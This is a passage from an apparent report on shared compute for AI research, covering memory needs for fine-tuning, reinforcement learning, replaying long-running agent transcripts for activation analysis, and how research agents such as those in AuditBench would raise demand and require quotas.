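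Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters needs private hardware. A common training set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, their gradients and the running averages that guide each update. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1,120 GB, which fills the memory of an H200 node before any training text is processed. A group that needs only an adapter could train it on a service such as Tinker and study the result on a shared host, if the host accepts outside adapters.

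In **reinforcement learning**, the model generates answers and training rewards the better ones, and this process repeats thousands of times. The model's parameters change throughout the experiment, so other people cannot use the same copy unless the changes are confined to an adapter.

**Long-running agents** can work for hours and need to run programs or use websites, which the operators of a server for short experiments have good reason to forbid. Researchers can partly get around this by running the agent elsewhere and saving its transcript. If they give the same text to a hosted copy of the same model, it will compute almost exactly the same activations, and they can examine those from the moment the agent did something suspicious. This works only for reading activations, because an intervention could change what the agent does next, and the researcher would have to continue the task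 from there.

**Theory** needs neither a hosted model nor an allocation until someone wants to test one of its predictions. A group also needs neither to study very small models that it can train itself, where full control of the training data matters more than size.

### How research agents would change demand

Agents that design and run experiments would send a shared model many more requests than people do. If each request took 20 seconds, a server running one at a time could handle 180 an hour. A person who thinks for three minutes between requests would send 18 an hour, so ten people working at once would fill the server. An agent that takes 20 seconds to choose its next experiment would send 90 an hour, so two agents would fill it.

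In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools. That made 11,648 investigations, each involving many messages to the model. A free service without proposals or quotas could not support many projects of this size.

More experiments would not necessarily bring more discoveries. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence but did not help the agent, because it used them too little, could not distinguish that evidence from noise or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. An agent that tests 1,000 false hypotheses will also get about 50 false positives at the usual 5% significance threshold.

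A facility could give each user a daily allowance of GPU time, however many agents they run, and let short requests go ahead of long ones. Anyone who needed more would submit a brief proposal stating what the agent will test and when it will stop. The largest projects would do better with their own allocation, because an agent that runs around the clock leaves few of the idle hours that make sharing cheaper.
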